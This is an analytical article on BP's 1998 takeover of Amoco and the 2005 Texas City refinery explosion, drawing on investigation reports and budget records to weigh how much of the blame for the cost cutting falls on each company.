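# BP's 1998 merger with Amoco, the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, and the comparison with mergers of AI laboratories

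## The merger, the refinery and the investigations

BP, the British oil company, took over the American oil company Amoco on 31 December 1998 and acquired its refinery at Texas City, 30 miles southeast of Houston. On 23 March 2005, as operators restarted one of the refinery's units after maintenance, an explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final investigation report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency.

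The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that cost cutting and a failure to invest, by Amoco in the 1990s and then by BP, had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. It also found that poorly managed mergers, leadership changes and reorganizations had greatly increased the risk. The CSB therefore blamed both the merger and the problems BP inherited, and it is hard to work out how much of the blame belongs to each. A similar question arises for companies that develop AI, some of which have combined whole research organizations under one leadership.

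### The deal

BP and Amoco announced their agreement on 11 August 1998. Amoco's shareholders were to exchange their shares for BP shares worth about $48.2 billion at the time, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of The British Petroleum Company p.l.c.*, an antitrust complaint from April 1999. BP's shareholders would hold about 60 percent of the combined company, BP Amoco, and Amoco's about 40 percent. The companies closed the deal shortly after 9 p.m. in London on 31 December 1998, by which time it was worth $53 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP-Amoco finish merger after FTC approval* (1999). The late hour is probably why some documents, including the CSB's report, date the merger to 1999.

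BP and Amoco called their deal a merger, and their accountants treated it as one, but BP looks much more like a buyer when it comes to control. The combined company was based in London and led by BP's chief executive, John Browne, and BP nominated 13 of its 22 directors. The Los Angeles Times' *BP Exec Says Most Job Cuts Will Occur in U.S.* described the deal as "essentially a takeover of Amoco by BP". Amoco did get some senior posts. Rhodes and Crow, in *BP/Amoco merger creates third 'supermajor'*, reported that Amoco's president, William Lowrie, would become a deputy chief executive in charge of refining, marketing and chemicals, which put someone from Amoco above Texas City. He had left by 2000, according to Process Engineering's *Merger fallout reaps jobs at BP Amoco*.

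The two companies sold the deal to investors largely on cost savings. Amoco's *Form 8-K* (1998), a filing with the US securities regulator, reproduces the slides from the investor presentation, in which the companies promised $2 billion a year in pre-tax savings. Half of that came under the heading "organisational efficiency". The rest was $300 million from more selective oil exploration, $250 million each from purchasing and from merging duplicate operations, and $200 million from simpler business processes. None of the headings mentions maintenance, training or safety. But Browne told the same audience that half the savings would come from job cuts, most of them in the United States, and that the combined US refining and marketing business would be affected most. According to the slides, managers' pay would depend on delivering the savings.

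The companies had first spoken of 6,000 job cuts, but within months of the closing the figure was 10,000, roughly one job in ten. The Independent's *Another 3,000 jobs to go at BP Amoco* reported that the company planned to reach its $2 billion savings target almost a year early and to cut a fifth of its white-collar staff. In July 1999 Browne doubled the target to $4 billion a year. Harrison's *BP sets $4bn annual savings target* (1999) reported that $1.4 billion of this would come from refining and marketing, and that BP Amoco planned to dispose of about a third of its refining capacity. BP kept the Texas City refinery, but the refinery was therefore part of a business that its new owner was shrinking.

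These figures show what BP promised its shareholders across the whole company, but they do not show that anyone cut a maintenance budget at Texas City. If the two are linked, the link is the 25 percent budget cut that BP sought in 1999, and the evidence for that is in the refinery's own records.

Oil prices were also very low in 1998. Analysts whom Rhodes and Crow interviewed thought that low prices had pushed the companies into the merger, and The Independent attributed the faster job cuts to falling prices too. An independent Amoco would have faced the same market. Lowrie implied as much when he described the $2 billion as an addition to improvements that each company had already planned separately. The merger's effect on Texas City is the difference between what BP did there and what Amoco would have done under the same pressure. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so any estimate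 of its size has to rest on indirect evidence.

### The refinery

Texas City was BP's largest refinery worldwide and the third largest in the United States. Its oldest parts dated from 1934. By 2005 it had 29 oil refining units and four chemical units on 1,200 acres, could process about 470,000 barrels of crude oil a day, and could make about 2.5 percent of the gasoline sold in the country. BP employed about 1,800 people there, usually alongside around 2,000 contractors. The number of contractors could reach 6,000 at the peak of a turnaround, a planned shutdown of a unit for inspection and repair. Accidents had killed 23 people at the site in the 30 years before the explosion, and Amoco had owned it for most of that time.

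The mergers also increased the amount of American refining BP had to manage. The CSB states that BP went from one North American refinery in 1998 to five after it merged with Amoco and then, in 2000, acquired the American oil company ARCO. The starting figure is slightly low. Amoco's filing lists two BP refineries in the United States in August 1998, at Toledo, Ohio, and Alliance, Louisiana, and BP did not announce the sale of Alliance until July 1999. Amoco brought five more, so the combined company had seven for a while. After disposals and the ARCO deal, BP had Texas City and Whiting, Indiana, from Amoco; Carson, California, and Cherry Point, Washington, from ARCO; and Toledo, which it had acquired from Standard Oil of Ohio in 1987. BP had built none of the five, and it had owned four of them for less than seven years when Texas City exploded.

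### Process safety and management of change

People in the oil industry use the word "safety" for two different things. Personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers, for example with a railing that keeps a mechanic from falling off a platform. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, which are rare but can kill many people at once. One process safety measure is an alarm that warns operators before a tank of gasoline overflows. If the alarm fails, people who had nothing to do with the tank may die.

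The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, explained the difference between personal safety and process safety partly by who controls the hazard. A worker can often see a personal hazard and act on it, and the protections are few and simple. Process safety depends on many controls working together, including alarms, physical barriers, procedures, training, inspection and supervision. Several of these can lapse without anyone at the site noticing.

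Managers can also measure personal safety much more easily than process safety. US companies report a recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. The official rate leaves out deaths. BP included them in its own version, but counted a death the same as an injury. At a site with 1,800 employees, a rate of 1 means 18 cases a year, which is enough for a manager to follow a trend. Major explosions are far too rare to show a trend, and a refinery can run for many years without one while its equipment decays. According to the Baker Panel, the United States had no generally accepted measure of past process safety performance in 2007. The panel wanted companies to watch earlier signs as well, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection, but acknowledged that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

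Management of change is a formal review of the hazards a change may create, completed before anyone makes the change. Before engineers replace a valve with a different model, for example, they have to work out how the new valve could fail, correct the drawings and procedures, and get approval from someone competent to judge. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, has required such reviews at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule in force in 2005 covered changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not changes to organization, personnel or policy. A company could therefore merge with a rival, dismiss many of its engineers and cut its maintenance budget without OSHA requiring it to review how those decisions affected process safety.

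An organizational change review fills that gap by applying the same procedure to mergers, reorganizations, staffing and budgets. For example, before reducing a control room from two operators to one, managers would have to establish how a single operator would handle an emergency. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, had warned in its guidelines that acquisitions, major reorganizations and staffing changes can affect process safety, and British regulators issued guidance on the subject in 2003. But a 2002 survey cited by the CSB found that only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their programs. On paper, Texas City was ahead of most, since its policy required a review for changes to personnel, staffing and organization.

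To explain why a merger might raise the risk of an explosion, the CSB relies on Jack Philley, a process safety specialist who wrote about mergers in 2002. In his account, a company that buys an older and more dangerous plant takes time to bring it up to its own standards, and may never find the money to do so. Downsizing and reorganization can also push a company toward doing the minimum the law requires, with less monitoring and auditing than before. The CSB thought that BP had inherited a run-down refinery at Texas City in 1998 and been slow to fix it, and that BP's own actions had then made conditions worse.

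The CSB also called the explosion an "organizational accident", a term from the psychologist James Reason. As the CSB paraphrases his 1997 definition, these are rare events with severe consequences and multiple causes, which result from the actions of people at various levels of organizations that use complex and often high-risk technology. An operator who trusts a faulty gauge may come last in the sequence, but a full account also includes whoever put off the repair and whoever set the repair budget.

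This seems right, but it makes blame very easy to spread. Once people at every level count as contributors, an investigator who already knows the outcome can add almost any executive decision to the list of causes. The better test is whether documents or testimony connect a decision to a safeguard that was missing or broken on the day of the explosion.

### The two main inquiries

BP ran its own investigation of the explosion, but most of the public evidence about BP as an organization comes from the CSB and the Baker Panel, which had different jobs.

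The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine or regulate anyone. Its investigators reached Texas City the morning after the explosion. By March 2007 they had conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested instruments from the unit and examined electronic data from five years of earlier startups. Outside specialists helped with blast damage, vapor clouds, distillation and human factors. The CSB's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), a set of slides for a public meeting, calls this the most extensive investigation in the agency's history. The CSB modeled it on the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had given NASA's culture and structure as much weight as the piece of foam that struck the wing. The investigators therefore examined BP's management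 in London and OSHA's enforcement as well as the control room.

The CSB's task was to find causes, so most of what anyone can say about how the merger contributed to the explosion starts from its report. The report's main limitation is that it covers one disaster at one refinery. Investigators can trace a budget cut or a reorganization to a failed safeguard this way, but they cannot learn how often similar decisions at other refineries did no harm.

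Texas City had two further serious accidents in July and August 2005, and on 17 August the CSB called on BP's board to commission an independent panel on the company's safety oversight and safety culture, including how it managed refineries obtained through mergers and acquisitions. BP accepted the same day. In October it announced the 11-member Baker Panel, led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The members included a former director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, a union official who monitored refinery safety, a former member of the CSB's own board, and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips.

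BP paid for the panel. Under the charter, BP's chief executive also appointed the members and judged whether they were independent enough to serve, which was awkward because the panel had to assess his own oversight, among other things. But only the panel could remove a member, and it had sole control of the final text, though BP could comment and ask for factual corrections. The panel was to assess safety oversight and culture at all five of BP's US refineries and recommend improvements. It was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event", and it was to avoid duplicating the CSB's search for root causes, so its report makes no finding of its own on what caused the explosion.

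The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents, about half of them concerning Texas City. They also surveyed the refineries' employees and contractors, and 7,451 people (72 percent) replied. Technical consultants reviewed process safety at four of the refineries. For Texas City, the panel agreed to BP's request to use an audit that BP already owed OSHA under a legal settlement, and the panel could send its own consultants to observe.

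The panel collected more evidence than the CSB, but much of it is less reliable. The panel could not compel testimony or documents, and nobody spoke under oath. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with corporate managers and each refinery's senior managers, but not on those with hourly workers. BP declined to hand over individual performance contracts, which set out what it rewarded managers for achieving, and supplied examples or oral summaries instead. It also told the panel that it generally had no separate budget figures for process safety. The panel's survey took place in May 2006, fourteen months after the explosion, and there were no earlier results to compare it with, so it cannot show whether attitudes had worsened since the merger.

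The panel had the same kinds of evidence from five refineries with three different corporate histories, so it could compare them with one another. It had no similar evidence from other oil companies, so it declined to say whether BP's process safety was better or worse than theirs.

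## What the physical evidence shows about the explosion

The explosion happened in the refinery's isomerization unit, which made high-octane ingredients for gasoline. The unit included a distillation tower called the raffinate splitter, which used heat to separate raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier product. The startup procedure called for only about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom of the 170-foot tower, but on 23 March 2005 the tower filled to the top.

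The CSB reconstructed the sequence mainly from the flows, temperatures and pressures recorded by the unit's control system. The recorded liquid level was wrong, so investigators calculated the true level from how much liquid had entered and left the tower and how much it had expanded with heat. Rescue crews had also moved some valves without keeping a record, so the CSB worked out some of the original positions from interviews. The resulting uncertainty is small compared with the error in the level shown on the operators' screen, which reached 150 feet.

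### How the tower overflowed

Operators had shut down this part of the unit on 21 February for maintenance. At 2:15 a.m. on 23 March, the night crew began pumping raffinate back in. The level display measured only levels between about 4 and 9 feet. The operator stopped pumping when it read 99 percent, which should have meant just under 9 feet, but the tower held about 13 feet of liquid. The crew then paused the startup and left the valve at the bottom of the tower closed.

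The day crew learned very little about this. The operator who had filled the tower left about an hour before his shift ended, and the logbook had one vague line about it. People at a morning meeting came away understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. The crew also misunderstood one another about where to send the products. The board operator, who ran the unit from a central control room, believed he had been told to keep the heavier product out of storage, so he closed the outlet valve. The operators outside thought the instruction was about the lighter product.

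The board operator restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m., at about 35,000 gallons an hour, and the crew lit the furnace that heated the tower. For the next three hours, the displayed liquid level drifted down while liquid flowed into the tower and almost none came out, although a faulty flow reading showed some leaving.

| Time | Display reading | Height the display implied | Height the CSB calculated |
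|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower jumped because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left at the top. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier startups, so they vented gas through a hand-operated valve and turned down the furnace. The board operator, also worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59, and by 1:04 more was leaving than entering.

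The tower overflowed ten minutes later anyway. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so opening the outlet made the tower heat up faster. Its average temperature rose by almost 27°F in 14 minutes, and the liquid swelled. Venting the gas had also lowered the pressure and therefore the liquid's boiling point. Bubbles that had been collapsing in cold liquid now lasted and lifted the liquid above them. According to the CSB, less than 0.1 percent of the contents had to boil to push liquid over the top. Both corrections were reasonable, but they hastened the overflow because the crew made them without knowing that the tower was nearly full, and nobody stopped the feed.

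The liquid ran from the top of the tower into a pipe that led 148 feet down the outside to three relief valves, which open automatically when the pressure is too high. The weight of liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure at the valves, from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch (psi). The valves stayed open for six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons toward the blowdown drum, a vessel that receives emergency discharges. The drum vented to the open air through a tall stack. The drum and stack together could hold about 22,800 gallons. Some liquid drained into the sewer, but the rest reached the top of the stack within four and a half minutes, and witnesses saw a geyser about 20 feet high.

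The CSB calculated that about 7,600 gallons came out of the stack. That figure is less certain than the tower levels because it depends on how relief valves behave when liquid passes through them, and the manufacturers' published values differ. The investigators chose the values that best fitted the timeline and the witnesses' accounts, so the model's agreement with the timeline does not independently confirm the figure.

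### The vapor cloud and the ignition

About half the liquid evaporated as it fell, and more evaporated when it splashed onto equipment or pooled on the ground. The burned area covered about 200,000 square feet. A light wind was blowing toward the southeast, but the vapor also reached a group of occupied office trailers west of the drum. The CSB's modeling suggests that the air between the drum and the trailers was nearly still and that the vapor, which was heavier than air, spread over lower ground toward the trailers.

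The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m. Investigators considered four possible ignition points. Two were at the south end of the unit, but modeled explosions starting there did not reproduce the observed damage. The third was an electrical building near the drum, but the movement of its walls suggested a blast from outside. The fourth was a diesel pickup truck parked with its engine running about 25 feet from the drum. Witnesses noticed the engine racing as the vapor reached it, and one saw sparks from a backfire ignite the cloud. The slides from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's public meeting state that the truck was the source. The final report calls it the most likely source and adds that modeling alone cannot confirm it, which seems the better wording. The answer matters little for prevention, since the area had dozens of vehicles and a furnace, and another source could easily have ignited a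 cloud that size.

A vapor cloud burns fairly slowly in open air, but the flame speeds up as it passes around pipes and vessels, which raises the pressure. The blast reached at least 10 psi in the part of the unit where equipment was most densely packed and about 2.5 to 2.8 psi at the nearest trailers. Pipework between the unit and the trailers kept the flame moving fast, so the distance protected people less than the same distance of open ground would have.

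### The instruments

Five instruments that should have helped the crew did not work properly.

| Instrument | What it should have done | What it did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Shown the board operator the level at the bottom of the tower | Showed the level falling as the tower filled | Wrong density setting |
| Independent high-level alarm | Sounded at 7.9 feet, whatever the transmitter showed | Stayed silent | Worn, misaligned parts that jammed |
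| Sight glass | Let someone standing at the tower see the level | Showed nothing | Dark residue inside the glass |
| High-level alarm on the blowdown drum | Warned that the drum was filling | Stayed silent | A hole in its float |
| Vent valve | Let operators release gas from the top of the tower | Failed to open in tests before the startup | Unknown; the fault came and went |

The transmitter is the most important of the five. It sensed the level through the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid, so the reading rose as the liquid covered more of the body. Once the liquid covered it completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Hot raffinate is less dense than cold raffinate, so the reading fell as the furnace heated the tower.

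The CSB found that the transmitter was set for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. Raffinate is about 0.67 times as dense as water when cold and about 0.55 times at 300°F. The investigators calculated from workshop tests with other liquids that a fully submerged transmitter would read 78 percent in raffinate at 300°F. The screen showed the same reading at 1:04 p.m., so the difference in density accounts for both the size and the direction of the error. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid, and technicians did not normally receive the data sheets.

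The false reading was also easy to believe because the board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, and the independent alarm's silence seemed to confirm that it had. When the pressure jumped again at 1:14, he noticed that the blowdown drum alarm was silent too and concluded that he was still dealing with trapped gas.

The alarm connected to the transmitter did work. It sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. But operators had set it off 65 times over 19 startups and had run the tower for more than 50 hours with it active, so it was no longer a sign of anything unusual. The control screens showed the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate pages, and the system did not calculate the difference.

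Some of the faults mattered more than others. The broken vent valve did not cause the tower to overfill. A working alarm on the drum could not have prevented the release, but the CSB thought it might have led the operators to sound the evacuation alarm. Liquid reached the drum more than five minutes before the explosion, which was probably enough time for at least some people to leave the trailers. A working high-level alarm on the tower would have sounded during the night, when the operator could still have reported that the tower was too full. It is doubtful that he would have, given how the crews treated the alarm that did sound.

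All five instruments had a history of trouble. Operators had reported problems with the transmitter and the sight glass during the shutdown, and supervisors decided there was no time to repair the transmitter. On 22 March, technicians began checking the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up, then initialed the checks as complete. Don Holmstrom, the lead investigator, said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) that "managers turned away technicians and signed off on the instrument tests."

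An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible event because the transmitter and its alarm would prevent it. But the refinery had never put the tower's level instruments on its list of critical equipment, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years.

### The protection the unit lacked

The unit depended on people to notice a high liquid level and act. An automatic high-level shutdown would have cut off the feed, and perhaps the furnace. British regulators had recommended this kind of device after a very similar accident in 1994 at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where operators also pumped liquid into a tower for hours with the outlet shut.

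However, a shutdown works only if the sensor that triggers it works, so one wired to the jammed alarm at Texas City would have failed too. The CSB therefore recommended backup instruments and a system that operates separately from the normal controls. With working sensors, the shutdown would have stopped the sequence during the night, with the level below 10 feet.

A flare system would have acted after the relief valves opened. In such a system, a large vessel called a knockout drum catches the liquid, and a burner destroys the remaining vapor before it can form a cloud. Holmstrom said in 2005 that a properly designed and sized system would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapor.

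The relief valves discharged more than twice what the existing drum and stack could hold, so adding a burner to the same drum would not have been enough. At Milford Haven, the overfilled tower discharged into a flare system, and the pipe leaving the knockout drum broke. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a tower during a startup. The liquid filled the knockout drum and entered the fuel system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The industry's design guide listed 16 causes of excess pressure but did not cover an overfilled vessel.

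### The crew

The board operator was responsible for three units. BP had estimated that running them took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all three were operating steadily, and a startup requires far more attention. In 1996, Amoco had analyzed 15 years of its own records and found that incidents were ten times as likely during startups. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for startups, but nobody assigned one on 23 March.

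BP's guidelines also called for experienced supervisors or technical staff during a startup. One of the two day supervisors knew the unit well, but he arrived more than an hour late and left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency. The other had almost no experience with the unit and was busy with a neighboring one, where two experienced technicians were also working. The lead operator could have helped at the control board, but he was managing contractors, looking for a replacement part and training two new operators.

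From 12:45 until about 1:10 p.m., about 25 operators, engineers and supervisors, including the unit's superintendent, held a safety meeting in the control room, next to the board. The CSB examined whether the meeting had distracted the board operator and found no sign of distraction in his responses to alarms and readings.

The crew was probably also very tired. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and three colleagues had done so for 31 to 37 days. He told investigators that he was sleeping five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual, and the CSB calculated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep. BP set no limit on consecutive working days. The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed, because tired people tend to focus on one aspect of a problem, and the crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking why it was rising.

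This is plausible but hard to test. A rested operator would have seen the same false level, and earlier crews had departed from the procedure in many of the same ways. Fatigue may better explain why nobody compared the flow into the tower with the flow out during those three hours, but neither the training nor the written procedure covered that comparison.

### Why people were in the trailers

All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near the trailers, and none had a role in the startup. Twelve were in a double-wide trailer and three in the one beside it. They died of blunt force injuries, probably from pieces of the trailers.

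BP had placed ten trailers between the isomerization unit and a neighboring unit, the closest of them 121 feet from the blowdown drum. The trailers were for the turnaround of a third unit across the road, and the site was convenient. The refinery had put trailers there for years and had installed utility connections in 2002.

The refinery's rules required a management of change review for every new trailer. Staff began one for the double-wide in September 2004. The team correctly noted on a checklist that the trailer would stand within 350 feet of a process unit, so they had to analyze the explosion risk using a workbook that Amoco had written in 1995. Nobody on the team knew how to use it, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November, although two of the review's action items were still open and the unit's superintendent had never approved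 it. BP added the other nine trailers in January and February 2005 without any review.

A competent review might not have moved the trailers. The CSB found that Amoco's workbook underestimated how easily a blast could kill people in a trailer. The industry guidance behind the workbook relied mainly on damage to conventional buildings from earthquakes, bombs and storms. It also averaged the number of occupants over a year, which makes a trailer crowded for two months look nearly empty. BP had used a different method at its own refineries since the mid-1990s, but Texas City kept Amoco's after the merger and used it again for a site-wide review in 2002.

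Managers had some warning about this. In 2003, a network of turnaround staff from BP's refineries discussed by email whether trailers were too exposed to explosions. In September 2004, an email forwarded from Whiting pointed out the workbook's weaknesses. Texas City dismissed the concern because its checklist specified 350 feet, a distance at which a death was very unlikely. But the checklist only required an analysis for trailers closer than that and did not ban them. A ban would probably have saved everyone who died, but it would not have prevented every injury, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's slides report injuries in trailers as far as 479 feet from the drum.

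A formal safety review could also have cleared the area. For two years the refinery had required one before restarting any unit after a turnaround, and senior managers had to confirm that all nonessential people had left the unit and its surroundings. The coordinator responsible did not know that the rule applied to this startup, and nobody carried out the review.

### Earlier startups and releases

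The crew's most obvious departures from the written procedure were normal practice. The CSB's data cover 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one on 23 March 2005 that ended in the explosion. Operators filled the tower beyond the level transmitter's range in 15 of the 19, and in 14 of the 18 earlier ones. Only one of the 19 stayed within the limits for both level and pressure.

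Operators kept the level high during startups because it swung sharply, and they knew that if it fell too low, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid and be damaged. Nobody had taught them that a high level was also dangerous, and the refinery had set no upper limit. BP investigated none of the earlier startups.

These records weaken any explanation that rests on one careless crew, but the liquid rose higher on 23 March than in any of the earlier startups. Crews routinely filled the tower past 9 feet, but rarely kept feeding it for three hours with the outlet shut. The habit made that mistake much harder to notice, because crews were used to working above the range of their only level display, which could not show whether the liquid was at 13 feet or 130.

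The blowdown drum had a poor record as well. The CSB found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two were fires at the stack, and six released clouds of flammable vapor at or near ground level that happened not to ignite. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the operators, and its relief valves discharged into the same drum. In August 2004, a similar drum at a neighboring unit filled with liquid after its high-level alarm failed, and 840 gallons spilled, some of it from the top of the stack. Investigators of that spill focused on operator error and the alarm and did not question the drum's design.

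Five of the eight incidents happened under Amoco and three under BP, with BP's first coming just over two weeks after the merger. Amoco investigated two of its five as safety incidents and one as an environmental release, while BP investigated none of its three.

The dates help to separate the weaknesses BP inherited from those it added. The open stack dated from the 1950s, the transmitter's data sheet from 1975 and the trailer workbook from 1995, so the merger did not create those weaknesses, although BP had six years to correct them. The repeated failures of the tower's high-level alarm, the placing of the ten trailers and the 29 days without a rest all came in the two years before the explosion. Physical evidence can establish that these barriers failed, and sometimes when they became weak, but not why people left them that way. An alarm's worn parts look the same whether it went unrepaired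 for lack of money or through neglect. The refinery's budget papers are better evidence of the reasons because they record decisions not to pay for a flare and cuts to staff and training.

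## What the budget records show about cost cutting

In August 2002, after a study had found the Texas City refinery badly run down, BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had "gotten into such a poor state". BP responded with an internal report dated 28 October 2002. The *Texas City Refinery Retrospective Analysis* reviewed ten years of spending and concluded that the refinery's equipment and reliability problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade".

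The report is unusually good evidence because BP commissioned it more than two years before the explosion, when nobody had to explain a disaster or defend a lawsuit. The CSB took most of its long-run spending figures from this report.

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, the environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |
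| Fixed cash costs | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |

BP used the term "fixed cash costs" for spending that does not vary with output, such as pay, training and routine maintenance. Capital spending buys or replaces equipment. BP's figure for total maintenance combined routine maintenance, turnarounds and the capital needed to keep the plant safe and running, so it overlaps with the other three rows. For example, a dollar cut from routine maintenance lowers both fixed cash costs and total maintenance, so the percentages cannot meaningfully be added together.

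Starting in 1992 also makes the falls look larger. The Observer's *Leak shows BP knew of Texas risk* (2007) described slides from a November 2003 presentation to John Manzoni, then BP's head of refining and marketing. One slide showed the refinery's fixed costs falling from a peak of $727 million in the early 1990s to $347 million in 1999. That fall is also 52 percent, so the slide probably used the same figures as the Retrospective Analysis, with 1992 as the peak year. Some spending at a peak may well be waste that a company can cut without harm. But the Retrospective Analysis specifically criticized the cuts for taking no account of the maintenance this refinery needed.

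Its evidence that the cuts had made the refinery worse is weaker. Solomon Associates, which compares the performance of refineries, had placed Texas City in its lowest group for operational availability throughout 1992 to 2002, so the refinery was already doing badly before most of the cuts. The ranking is consistent with years of neglect, but it does not show that performance declined as spending fell.

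### The 25 percent order

On 15 July 1999, Browne announced a savings target of $4 billion, more than 20 percent of the company's 1998 costs. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP Amoco looks to slash costs further* (1999), he expected refining margins to average little more than $1 a barrel and competition to take away part of whatever refiners saved. If he was right, a refinery had to cut costs partly to keep up with its rivals.

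Individual businesses got a tougher target than the group. In an email sent the same day, Texas City's leaders described it as a cut of at least 25 percent in cash costs between 1998 and 2001. The head of refining and marketing told BP's refining executives to treat this more as a directive than as a loose target.

Texas City's managers had already promised, in a strategy paper of 12 July, to "aggressively drive costs out of the system at an accelerated pace" compared with other refiners. The refinery's fixed cash costs, adjusted for inflation, fell 23.2 percent between 1998 and 1999, almost the entire cut Browne wanted over three years. Managers cut plant maintenance, turnarounds, inspectors, engineers, supervisors, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. By October they were planning for about 15 percent fewer employees. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and to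 meet health, safety and environmental law fell by $33 million, or 45 percent, to about $40 million.

If the order reached the refinery only in July, it cannot account for all of the savings, because half the year had already passed. Some probably came from the job cuts BP had announced with the merger, and some may have come from plans Amoco's managers made in 1998. The managers may also have heard about the target before July, because the CSB gives no month for the conversation with the refining executives.

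The business unit leader at another BP refinery, who was responsible for both its profit and its safety, refused to carry out the order in full. He thought that cutting another 25 percent after the cuts of the 1990s would be unsafe. The CSB does not name him or the refinery, but his refusal shows that a manager could already see the danger in 1999. At Texas City, by contrast, the prevailing culture was "to accept cost reductions without challenge", according to the Retrospective Analysis.

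Holmstrom, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's lead investigator, said in the board's press release (2007) that BP's executives had cut spending without assessing the effect on safety. Texas City also did not carry out the organizational change review that its own policy required for the 25 percent cut.

### How much of the cutting was Amoco's

The CSB blames Amoco and then BP for the cost cutting but does not say how much of it each company did. The published figures allow a rough division for fixed costs. If the 1992 level is set at 100, a fall of 52 percent leaves 48 in 1999. If costs fell by 23.2 percent between 1998 and 1999, the 1998 level was 48 divided by 0.768, or 62.5. The dollar figures below come from applying the same calculation to the amounts in The Observer.

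| | Amoco, 1992–1998 | BP, 1998–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Level at start and end | 100 to 62.5 | 62.5 to 48 |
| Points cut | 37.5 | 14.5 |
| Share of the whole cut | 72% | 28% |
| Amount cut | about $275 million | about $105 million |
| Average cut per year | 7.5% | 23.2% |

So Amoco made almost three quarters of the cut, but BP cut at about three times Amoco's yearly pace. (In points per year instead of percentages, BP's pace was a little over twice Amoco's.)

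The merger's effect is smaller than BP's share of the cuts, because Amoco would probably have kept cutting. If Amoco had continued at its average pace, the level in 1999 would have been about 58 instead of 48. The merger would then account for about 10 of the 52 points, or roughly $70 million a year, which is about a sixth of the money the refinery would otherwise have had. This estimate is very rough, because Amoco might have cut faster than before, given how low oil prices were in 1998, or more slowly if it had run out of easy savings.

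The calculation also combines two figures that may not be comparable. The 23.2 percent is adjusted for inflation, but the CSB does not say whether the 52 percent is. If it is not, the result changes little. Adjusting for the price increase of about 2 percent in 1999 puts the 1998 level at about 61 and raises Amoco's share to about 75 percent. It would matter more if the two figures covered different costs, for example if only one included services that the refinery shared with neighboring plants. The published figures are not detailed enough to check this.

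Capital spending dropped most sharply during BP's first two years as owner, according to The Observer's description of BP's own graph. The average for capital spending therefore does not seem to obscure a year in which Amoco cut as deeply as BP did, though averages for other spending could.

A company's share of the blame can differ from its share of the cuts. Equipment that nobody replaces for six years wears out even if the owner changes, and this counts against Amoco. But the later cuts fell on a refinery that had already lost more than a third of its fixed spending, so there was probably less left to cut safely. The 25 percent cut was the same for every refinery, regardless of how much each had already lost. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007), the CSB's chairman told Congress that such policies were "particularly imprudent" given the age and condition of some of the plants BP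 had just acquired.

To show that the cuts contributed to the explosion, one has to trace a particular cut to a safeguard that was missing on 23 March 2005. Totals like these are not detailed enough for that, but the records make it possible for training, board operators and the flare.

### Training

The training budget fell from $2.8 million in 1998 to $1.4 million in 2004, and the training staff fell from 28 to eight. These figures cover a group of BP sites south of Houston. Texas City received about 60 percent of the total, so its share fell from roughly $1.7 million to $0.8 million, and from about 17 people to five. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (2006) lists 30 training staff in 1997, so nearly all of the staff reduction came after the merger.

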